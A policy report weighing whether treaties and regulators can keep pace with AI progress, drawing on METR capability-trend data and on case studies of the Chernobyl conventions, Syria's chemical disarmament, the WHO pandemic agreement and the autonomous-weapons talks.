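# Whether Institutions for Coordination Can Be Built as Fast as AI Advances

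## The claim, the stages of building an institution, and the pace of AI

International institutions, such as treaties, inspectorates and regulators, are the standing arrangements through which states make common rules and hold one another to them. Most took years to build, and some took decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether that is too slow, because companies are competing hard to release markedly stronger models and do so every few months. Shouqing Zhu, an adviser at the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, asked this in *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?*, published by Eco-Business. He drew on the economist Douglass North, who observed that institutions change when new conditions create uncertainties that the old rules cannot manage. If North was right, rules usually trail the problem, and the important question is how far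 behind they are.

Some people expect AI systems that do what their users intend to draft texts, search for deals and negotiate fast enough for institutions to keep up with AI. Others reply that people must still approve, trust and accept the result, which takes time however quickly a machine produces the text.

### Four parts and five stages

To compare cases, this report defines an institution as something with rules, members, a way to make decisions and a way to check that members follow the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all four. It bans the production and use of chemical weapons, it has 193 member states, its members vote at a yearly conference, and inspectors from an organisation in The Hague visit factories and stockpiles. A summit declaration has signatories and something like rules, but it doesn't meet the definition because it usually has no way to make decisions or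 check compliance.

Building an institution takes five stages, and the same convention gives an example of each.

- Preparation: experts gather facts and write early drafts. From 1977 Finland published laboratory methods for identifying chemical warfare agents.
- Bargaining: states negotiate the text. They did so in Geneva through the 1980s and finished in September 1992.
- Approval: each state decides whether to bind itself, normally by ratification, the formal act that follows its legislature's consent. The convention needed 65 ratifications before its entry into force, the date from which a treaty binds its parties, and reached that date in April 1997.
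- Build-up: someone hires staff, trains inspectors and buys equipment. A preparatory commission in The Hague did this while states were still ratifying.
- Revision: members correct the agreement. In November 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals.

The stages overlap, and some involve much more writing than others. The convention entered into force about 55 months after its text was finished. Part of that wait was deliberate, because the text ruled out entry into force sooner than two years after the convention opened for signature.

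### The case that AI closes the gap

Deals can fail even when every party would gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists several reasons: nobody spots the deal, negotiating takes too much effort, one side would have to reveal a secret that weakens its hand, or one side cannot credibly promise to keep its word. Forethought sees a possible AI remedy for each. AI brokers could look for deals that no human would have had time to find, and AI diplomats could work out the terms between rivals. Two AI delegates, each negotiating for one principal, could exchange secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. "Treaty bots" could enforce an agreement in a way that both sides can inspect, and surveillance that preserves privacy could help with verification, which means checking that the other parties are complying.

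Forethought gives the example of biological weapons. Probably every major country would prefer a world without them, but a ban is very hard to verify and enforce. If AI made compliance easy to check, states might be able to reach an agreement they have wanted for decades. This is a bigger claim than that AI could speed up drafting.

The optimists' best point is that the progress that creates the problem also improves the tools for solving it, so AI negotiators get better as AI systems get more dangerous. Researchers have already tested AI mediators, which help several parties find a text they can all accept. Some people go further and would put off nearly everything except alignment (making AI do what its users intend). They argue that treaties will not matter if alignment fails, and that if it succeeds, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) can help write them.

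### The case that people set the pace

An AI system can quickly give a parliament a flawless draft, but the parliament still has to find time for it, hear objections and vote, and its members have to be willing to defend the vote at home. Trust takes longer to build, because a government comes to believe a rival's promise largely by watching the rival keep earlier ones, and nobody can do that ten times faster. Inspectors have to travel to the buildings they inspect. Haste may even reduce public acceptance, since people who had no chance to follow a negotiation have little reason to regard the outcome as their own.

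Forethought concedes much of this. In a passage on time lags, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* grants that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence might not shorten this dramatically. Terms of political office last years. Officials choose advisers partly for loyalty and personal acquaintance, so they may ignore good advice from AI as they now ignore it from people. When Forethought published the paper in March 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use even the best publicly available models.

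Optimists can answer that many delays are choices. Negotiators put that two-year minimum into the chemical weapons treaty and could have left it out. Governments also sometimes move very fast when they are frightened.

The disagreement depends on how long each stage of building an institution takes. Suppose an agreement takes ten years, six of them spent on preparation and bargaining, and AI cuts those six to nothing. The process still takes four years, so it is only two and a half times as fast. Even this overstates the gain, because bargaining includes a lot of waiting for an election, for a rival's new leader, or for a government to decide whether it wants a deal. Faster drafting doesn't shorten those waits. The dates of past agreements, sorted by stage, therefore give an upper limit on the time that faster drafting alone could have saved.

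### How fast AI is moving

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do a set of tasks against the clock, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is taken to be

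p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In its January revision, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time of the time horizon at 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Four months has since become the usual round figure, and it also appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

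At four months per doubling, a three-year negotiation spans nine doublings and a five-month negotiation spans one and a quarter.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | Doublings in five months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5.6 | 48-fold | 0.8 | 1.7-fold |
| Four months | 9 | 512-fold | 1.25 | 2.4-fold |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000-fold | 1.7 | 3.3-fold |

Delegates who finish in five months are still dealing with roughly the technology they studied at the start. In the three-year case, models would go from managing one-hour tasks on the first day to managing tasks of about 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Any limit the delegates wrote in the first year based on what models could do at the time would be badly out of date. The chemical weapons treaty took 55 months to go from finished text to entry into force, which at this pace would be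 enough time for almost 14 doublings.

Earlier results give a rough check. METR's January table lists the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold rise in under three years, or a doubling about every five months.

### What the horizon leaves out

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In a March analysis, METR (2026) reported that the margin of error on a single model's horizon was often a factor of two in both directions. The suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and when METR dropped the 15 per cent or so that were public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from twelve hours to a little over seven. Correcting one modelling mistake had already cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per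 cent. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the doubling time.

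METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the most common misreadings of the horizon. Values above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite METR was using in mid-2026. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each self-contained and automatically scored, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low bar: for Opus 4.6, the horizon was twelve hours at 50 per cent success but somewhat over one hour at 80 per cent.

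OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are far below what the benchmark suggests, but they rose quickly. By October agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long, which implies that the length of task they can handle doubled in less than seven months, if the mix of tasks stayed much the same. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both readings can be right, since they concern different levels of reliability, and an institution would care about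 the higher one.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and most of the work of negotiation can't be checked that way. If this pattern holds, the abilities that make AI hard to govern will grow faster than the abilities that would help to govern it, and the optimists' claim that problem and remedy improve together will be much weaker.

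### An intelligence explosion and the time to deliberate

Everything above assumes a steady doubling time. That assumption would fail in an intelligence explosion, in which AI would do the research that improves AI and progress would speed up. The central claim of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that this could pack a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

Forethought estimates that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, and raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That exceeds the requirement by enough that the conclusion would hold even if the inputs were quite seriously wrong. The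 conclusion depends more on the premise that AI will match human researchers at all, which Forethought expects within two decades.

To illustrate such a decade, Forethought imagines the last century running at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months. This version speeds up the diplomats too, which would not happen in reality, so Forethought offers a better comparison: a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have mostly learned by making mistakes and correcting them over years, and such a decade would leave little time for that or for long deliberation.

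Evidence that the acceleration has begun appeared in November 2026, and it is hard to weigh. METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the gain to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Critics also pointed out that METR depends on the company's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

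Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, because computing power for experiments could still become the bottleneck, and he calls an explosion far from inevitable. Readers tended to merge these two conclusions.

Forethought's advice does not depend on certainty here. It would leave many problems to later and better AI, but it identifies some agreements that states can reach only early. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if it reaches superintelligence first, since neither knows who will win and a sure 20 per cent of the gains is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one of them has a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms instead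 of bargaining, it has no reason to sign. The two countries would have to at least negotiate and approve such a deal while the race was still open.

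## Two agreements made within months: Chernobyl 1986 and Syria 2013

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, and five months later frightened governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. The United States and Russia agreed on how to destroy Syria's chemical weapons 24 days after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. Both negotiations would have been quick enough for AI at its current pace, but they relied on work that others had finished years earlier.

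### Chernobyl: four weeks of drafting

The Soviet government did not announce the accident for two days, and by then Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Governments downwind turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. At an IAEA session in September, according to the agency's record, a delegate complained that the delay had made it harder for several countries to protect their people.

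Australia proposed negotiations in early May, and on 21 May the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for experts to draft two treaties. Experts from 62 states drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The member states adopted both texts at a special session on 26 September.

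Under the Convention on Early Notification, a state must warn its neighbours at once if an accident at a reactor, fuel plant or waste store has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" to them. It must then tell them when and where the accident happened and give them the data they need to protect people. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a state can ask for help after an accident. A state that receives a request must answer promptly, but it may refuse.

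The notification treaty took effect 31 days after its adoption. It required the consent of only three states, compared with 65 for the chemical weapons treaty, and a signature could count as consent. Three states consented on the first day, so the thirty-day waiting period began immediately (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that most countries with working reactors promised to follow the warning rules in the meantime. The assistance convention took effect in February 1987.

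### What existed before the accident

The IAEA had been working on how to respond to radiation accidents for 27 years before Chernobyl. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the work back to a 1959 plan for sending help after such accidents, followed by an agreement with four Nordic countries in 1963 and model agreements in 1967. A group of experts resumed the work in 1982 and produced two sets of guidelines, one on assistance and one on warnings.

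The 1986 drafters copied a good deal from the second set of guidelines, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). These already contained the phrase about radiological safety significance and listed what a neighbouring country would need to know, including the time and nature of the accident, the character of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures. Article 5 of the treaty has nearly the same list. Agency staff prepared draft treaties, and the experts started from those.

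Most governments had not wanted a treaty before 1986. The United States had proposed one in 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The American expert told the final meeting in Vienna that other countries had not been ready until the last few months. Chernobyl changed their minds partly because many of them wanted to keep building reactors. An Indonesian delegate said the accident had dealt nuclear energy a near-fatal blow, according to the IAEA record. Italy's expert said his government would find it hard to continue with nuclear power without public support. A treaty that reassured the public was therefore also good for the industry.

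### What the drafters left out

The experts spent much of their four weeks arguing about nuclear weapons. Most wanted states to report accidents involving weapons too, but two of the five nuclear-weapon states refused. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of them. The compromise was Article 3, a single sentence under which states "may" report other accidents, and all five powers promised to do so voluntarily. The delay came from what governments were willing to accept, so better drafting tools would not have shortened it.

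The texts had other gaps. The drafters never defined "radiological safety significance", so the state that has had the accident judges whether it must report it. Experts from Switzerland, Canada, Portugal and the Netherlands raised this problem. The 1985 guidelines had a firmer trigger, under which a state was to warn its neighbour as soon as a plant alerted the local authorities, if the plant's emergency zone reached across the border. The drafters dropped that trigger. They also dropped joint emergency planning, which Iran's expert tried to restore and the American expert opposed. Nobody settled who should compensate people harmed abroad. Several governments welcomed the treaties' lack of extra costs for the agency.

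In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that probably came from the southern Urals. The doses were harmless, Russia denied having had an accident, and no state sent a notification. Whether any state broke the treaty depends on how one interprets the term that the drafters left open.

The drafters did win one concession: the duty to notify covers military reactors, which Switzerland's expert called a first for a multilateral agreement. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, considers the two conventions a considerable achievement but thinks they also show how determined governments were to keep national control of nuclear matters. The notification convention does not meet this report's definition of an institution either. It has rules, members and an amendment procedure, but nobody checks whether states report what they should.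 It has still lasted, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* counts 136 parties.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Rules on how states run their reactors took much longer. The IAEA had long issued safety standards, but these were only recommendations, according to a later IAEA account. States adopted the binding Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996.

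The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to keep their nuclear regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, license every plant, and review the safety of old ones. If a government can't bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to close it. Each member also defends a report on its own record to the others at regular meetings. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect, 17 of them from states with working reactors.

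The difference in speed most likely comes from what the treaties require. A duty to warn requires almost nothing of a government until something goes wrong, whereas a duty to license and upgrade plants costs money every year. Fear had not faded in the meantime. If anything, Western governments had become more worried about the Soviet bloc's ageing reactors after the bloc collapsed.

The IAEA could also be slow when no disaster prompted it to act. States began considering a convention on guarding nuclear material in 1975, adopted it in 1979 and brought it into force in February 1987.

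### Syria: 24 days to a plan

In 2013 Syria was one of the few countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in Ghouta on a relatively large scale, and the United States put the dead at more than 1,400. President Obama blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes, which Russia, Syria's strongest ally, wanted to prevent. After three days of talks in Geneva, the American and Russian foreign ministers announced a joint plan on 14 September, and Syria deposited its accession to the convention the same day.

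The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs the inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gave Syria a week to list its weapons and sites. Syria also had to give inspectors immediate access to any site, destroy its production equipment by November, and eliminate all its chemical weapons and equipment in the first half of 2014. The convention normally gives members ten years to destroy their stocks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Questions on U.S.-Russian Framework to Remove Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013).

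The OPCW's council adopted the plan on 27 September, and the UN Security Council endorsed it within hours in Resolution 2118. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 41 days after the attack.

The Syria agreement required no new institution. Under threat of bombing, Syria joined the OPCW, which had taken some twenty years to build and already had trained inspectors and laboratories. The convention already had a clause for late joiners that let the council set a special timetable and stricter inspections, and the United States and Russia based their plan on it. Their National Security Councils had also worked out a "universal matrix" of the steps needed to destroy the weapons. President Assad could approve the deal by decree.

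By the end of October inspectors had confirmed that Syria had wrecked the equipment at the plants it had declared. Removing the chemicals during a civil war took longer, and Syria missed several deadlines. The last of roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left by sea on 23 June 2014, ten months after the attack.

### What the Syrian deal missed

Inspectors could remove only the chemical weapons they knew about. The OPCW soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, and a team began working through them in April 2014. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN–OPCW inquiry held the Syrian government responsible. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 undeclared chemical weapons sites.

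The haste left enforcement weak. In the framework, the two powers agreed that the Security Council "should impose measures" if Syria cheated, but doing so would take another vote, which Russia could veto. Right after the first vote, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the resolution contained nothing coercive and that the council would need 100 per cent proof of any violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end the joint inquiry.

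Most rebel groups rejected the deal because they felt it gave Assad international legitimacy, the Arms Control Association reported. The deal also left practical questions for later, including who would protect the inspectors and whether the UN and the OPCW would need a further agreement between themselves, according to a clause-by-clause analysis on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

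The Syrian deal was probably still worth making. A longer negotiation might have produced a more honest declaration, but a government that meant to cheat could have done so anyway, and 1,300 tonnes of chemicals would have stayed in a war zone during the talks.

### Does AI governance have to wait for a crisis?

Some people conclude from cases like these that serious AI governance will come only after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies by treaty, and China can't accept a deal that lets outsiders examine confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wilkinson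 and colleagues want governments to have draft agreements and agreed red lines ready in case a disaster happens.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that some AI executives see a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster as the best case because it might finally push governments to regulate, according to Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*.

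The history of the notification treaty supports Wilkinson and colleagues on two points. Governments rejected the idea in 1981 and accepted it in 1986, so the accident persuaded them when argument had not. They could act that summer because the IAEA had guidelines to draw on and a place to meet. Chatham House credits the agency with part of the success. The Option Space, a newsletter, compares past disasters and similarly concludes that a crisis leads to international action only if five conditions are already in place.

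A crisis does not guarantee an agreement, however. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led only to a rejected proposal and some guidelines. Fallout from Chernobyl landed on other countries, which gave dozens of governments their own reason to act. An AI disaster confined to one country or one company might not give other governments such a reason.

People may also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of a terrorist who makes a bioweapon with an AI system's help. AI companies could respond that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. The website also argues that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any disaster people survive would involve a much weaker system and might not teach them to fear the stronger one.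 The first argument applies to any disaster, but the second matters only if a superintelligence could arrive suddenly.

Both cases differ from AI in the pressure to reach an agreement. In 1986 the nuclear industry needed a treaty to win back the public, whereas AI companies, as Wilkinson and colleagues stress, work in a market that rewards secrecy and speed. In 2013 two great powers imposed terms on a weak state that one of them was ready to bomb. With AI, the United States and China would themselves have to accept the limits, and nobody is in a position to threaten both.

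The speed of agreement also depends on the kind of rule. The 1986 agreement suggests that an AI disaster might lead within months to a duty to report accidents. A reporting arrangement may not even need a disaster, since the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Limits on training, with inspectors in data centres, would require far more of governments than the Convention on Nuclear Safety did, and that convention took eight years even after Chernobyl. Inspectors reached Syria in 41 days only because the OPCW already employed them. Anyone who expects an AI crisis therefore has good reason to train inspectors now. A commentary from the National University of Singapore similarly urges turning public worry into institutions before the worry fades or a crisis forces action.

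### Dates by stage

| Stage | Notification and assistance conventions | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Syria's chemical disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1959 aid plan; guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | IAEA safety standards; call for a treaty in 1991 | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997; US–Russian matrix |
| Bargaining | 21 July to 15 August 1986 | 1992 to June 1994 | 12 to 14 September 2013 |
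| Approval | Adopted 26 September 1986; in force 27 October 1986 (notification) and 26 February 1987 (assistance) | Open for signature September 1994; in force October 1996 | Accession 14 September 2013; OPCW and Security Council votes 27 September; in force for Syria 14 October |
| Build-up | No new body; the IAEA took on the work | National reports; first review meeting in 1999 | Inspectors in Syria from 1 October 2013; last declared chemicals out 23 June 2014 |
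| Revision | No amendments | Attempt to amend failed in 2015; members issued a non-binding declaration | Corrections to Syria's declaration from 2014 |

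## Two slow negotiations: the pandemic agreement and autonomous weapons

Covid-19 killed millions of people and frightened governments at least as badly as Chernobyl had, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, could host talks. Yet five years after WHO members decided to write a pandemic treaty, no state can sign it. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and there are still no binding rules. Some delegations would have benefited greatly from the extra drafting and negotiating labour that optimists think AI could supply to speed up such talks, but a shortage of labour explains only a small part of either delay.

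### The pandemic agreement since 2021

In December 2021 WHO's members set up a negotiating body and gave it until May 2024 to produce a text. It first met in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had held nine sessions by March 2024, according to South Centre's *The WHO Intergovernmental Negotiating Body Process and the revised draft* (2024).

The ninth session was meant to be the last. Delegates began it with a draft of about 30 pages and added so many proposals that it passed 100, with rival clauses in square brackets, which mark wording that not everyone has accepted. The six officials running the talks then cut the draft to 23 pages and released it on 22 April. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that they considered it ready for consensus and wanted to stop countries from proposing edits. But negotiators missed their 10 May deadline (Cullinan and Fletcher, 2024, *WHO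 Member States Miss Deadline for Agreement on Pandemic Accord*), and two more weeks of talks did not produce a deal either.

This was close to a direct test of whether better drafting would have settled the disagreement. A small team turned 100 pages of contradictions into a clean text in less than four weeks. An AI system might have done it overnight, but the delegations would still have disagreed. Some delegations complained in March that the earlier draft left out their proposals and the compromises they had reached in small groups, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic (Dis) Agreement Talks Limp into Extra Time*, and Switzerland at first refused to accept the draft. An AI mediator that kept track of every proposal might have drawn fewer such complaints.

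The World Health Assembly extended the pandemic agreement talks by a year. By the time they resumed in July 2024, wars, elections and inflation were pushing pandemics down the political agenda, according to Think Global Health's *Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume with Global Equity at Stake*.

The United States stopped attending the negotiations in 2025, after the second Trump administration announced the country's withdrawal from WHO. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) reports that some observers thought the US absence made the other delegations more willing to compromise. The last scheduled session, in April, ended on a Saturday morning after 24 hours of continuous bargaining, with one article still open. Negotiators settled it early the following Wednesday. In May Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote, and a committee approved the text by 124 votes to none, with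 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025.

### The clauses that took the time

Only Article 11, on technology transfer, was still open that Saturday. Poorer countries had waited for vaccines during Covid-19 and wanted a way to make companies share manufacturing know-how in the next emergency. Other governments would accept only voluntary sharing. By 23 March 2024, 50 countries had proposed bracketed wording for this article alone, according to Health Policy Watch.

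A footnote of 33 words ended the dispute. It defines "as mutually agreed", the phrase attached to technology transfer throughout the treaty, as willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms, without prejudice to rights and obligations under other international agreements. The word "willingly" satisfied the countries that wanted voluntary sharing, and the final clause protected governments' existing powers under World Trade Organization rules to override patents. An AI mediator could plausibly have suggested this footnote in 2023, but it is doubtful that anyone would have accepted it before the last week of negotiations, since delegations seldom give up a position while they still have time to defend it.

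Article 12, on sharing pathogens and benefits, was harder to agree on. Under it, a country that found a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies developed from them. Countries were arguing over this kind of exchange before Covid-19. Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples abroad in 2007 because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members did not agree on a framework until 2011, and it covered only influenza.

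The text WHO (2025) adopted sets out part of the bargain. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its output as it is produced. At least half of that would be donated, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. Negotiators left almost everything else to an annex, including who counts as a participating manufacturer and which pathogens the system covers. RTÉ reported that they postponed the annex to get the bulk of the deal through. But under Article 31, the treaty cannot open for signature until the assembly has adopted the annex. This protects the countries that would supply samples, because nobody can bring the rest of the treaty into force and leave the benefits for later, but it also allows one unresolved dispute to hold up everything else.

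A new working group began work on the annex in July 2025, with a deadline of May 2026. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists six rounds of meetings between November and 1 May, totalling 30 days. When the last round ended without agreement, the assembly extended the deadline to May 2027.

The main dispute is over contracts for access to pathogens. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties from the start. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the European Union and other industrialised countries replied that such duties would slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to get samples elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that wealthier countries also want researchers to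 have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Others ask how WHO could collect anything from users it cannot identify.

In July 2026 the African states and the EU each presented a complete model. Buder finds that both include a network of laboratories that WHO would coordinate, recognised databases, and a permanent identifier linking each sample to its sequences. The models differ on who controls the data and when a user's obligations begin. In September delegates were still discussing what "pathogen with pandemic potential" means. Some saw no reason to rush given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). After another two-week round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the aim of finishing by May 2027.

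Sixty states must then ratify the treaty, which takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. WHO's tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At a similar pace, the pandemic agreement would take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after governments decided to negotiate it. Its enforcement would be mild, since members would report on themselves and a committee could respond only with non-binding recommendations.

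### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles. A 2021 conference ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres then set 2026 as the deadline for binding rules.

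Members decide by consensus, so any state can block a text by formally objecting, without needing allies or a persuasive argument. This makes agreement hard even among states that want it. If each of 128 members independently had a one per cent chance of objecting to a text, it would pass only about 28 per cent of the time. An AI mediator could improve those odds by spotting such objections early and suggesting wording that resolves them, but it could do little about a government that objects to being bound at all.

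In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where the majority decides, passed a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. A month later the convention's members held a five-day conference in Geneva. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. According to Mother Jones, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

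The experts now have two years to work out an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). She has a point, since members had never before agreed to draw up an instrument. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how members were applying the convention, which is one of the purposes of a review conference.

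"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. "Diplomats are very slow." His own delegation's experience suggests a different explanation. The seven countries arrived with a proposal that most of the others supported, but they lacked the consent of a few military powers, which the rule required.

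Governments can leave a forum that works by consensus and negotiate elsewhere. In 1996 members of the same convention could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside it. They signed one in December 1997, 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come quickly, but the states with the most advanced ones would probably not join. The same route would do much less to limit AI development, since most of the leading companies are American or Chinese.

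### Four causes of delay

Four different causes slowed these talks: conflict over who gains, advantage from waiting, missing facts, and a shortage of staff and expertise.

Conflict over who gains did the most to delay the pandemic agreement. By December 2025 the developing countries had drafted full contracts and the industrialised countries had explained their objections, so neither side lacked text. WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, said that developing countries feared they would share their viruses without any guarantee of vaccines, RTÉ reported. No drafting tool can supply that guarantee. AI brokers might still find trades that people have missed, as Forethought hopes. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) contains the sort of idea they might find. Governments could demand a company's contribution when they authorise or buy the finished product, where their leverage is strongest,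 instead of proving that the company used a particular sample. A broker that produced such ideas early might have saved months, but the parties would still have had to agree on who pays.

The advantage of waiting matters most for autonomous weapons, because a state that leads in the technology can keep developing it during the talks. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already steer themselves over the last 500 metres to the target. Armies find it harder to give up a weapon they rely on. Some opponents of binding rules have other reasons. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, an American advocacy organisation, told Fox News that some regulation was necessary but that binding the country to international rules can have lasting unintended consequences. Faster drafting does not give a state with either motive a reason to hurry. Faster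 progress in AI may make waiting more attractive, because the leaders stand to gain more from each year without limits.

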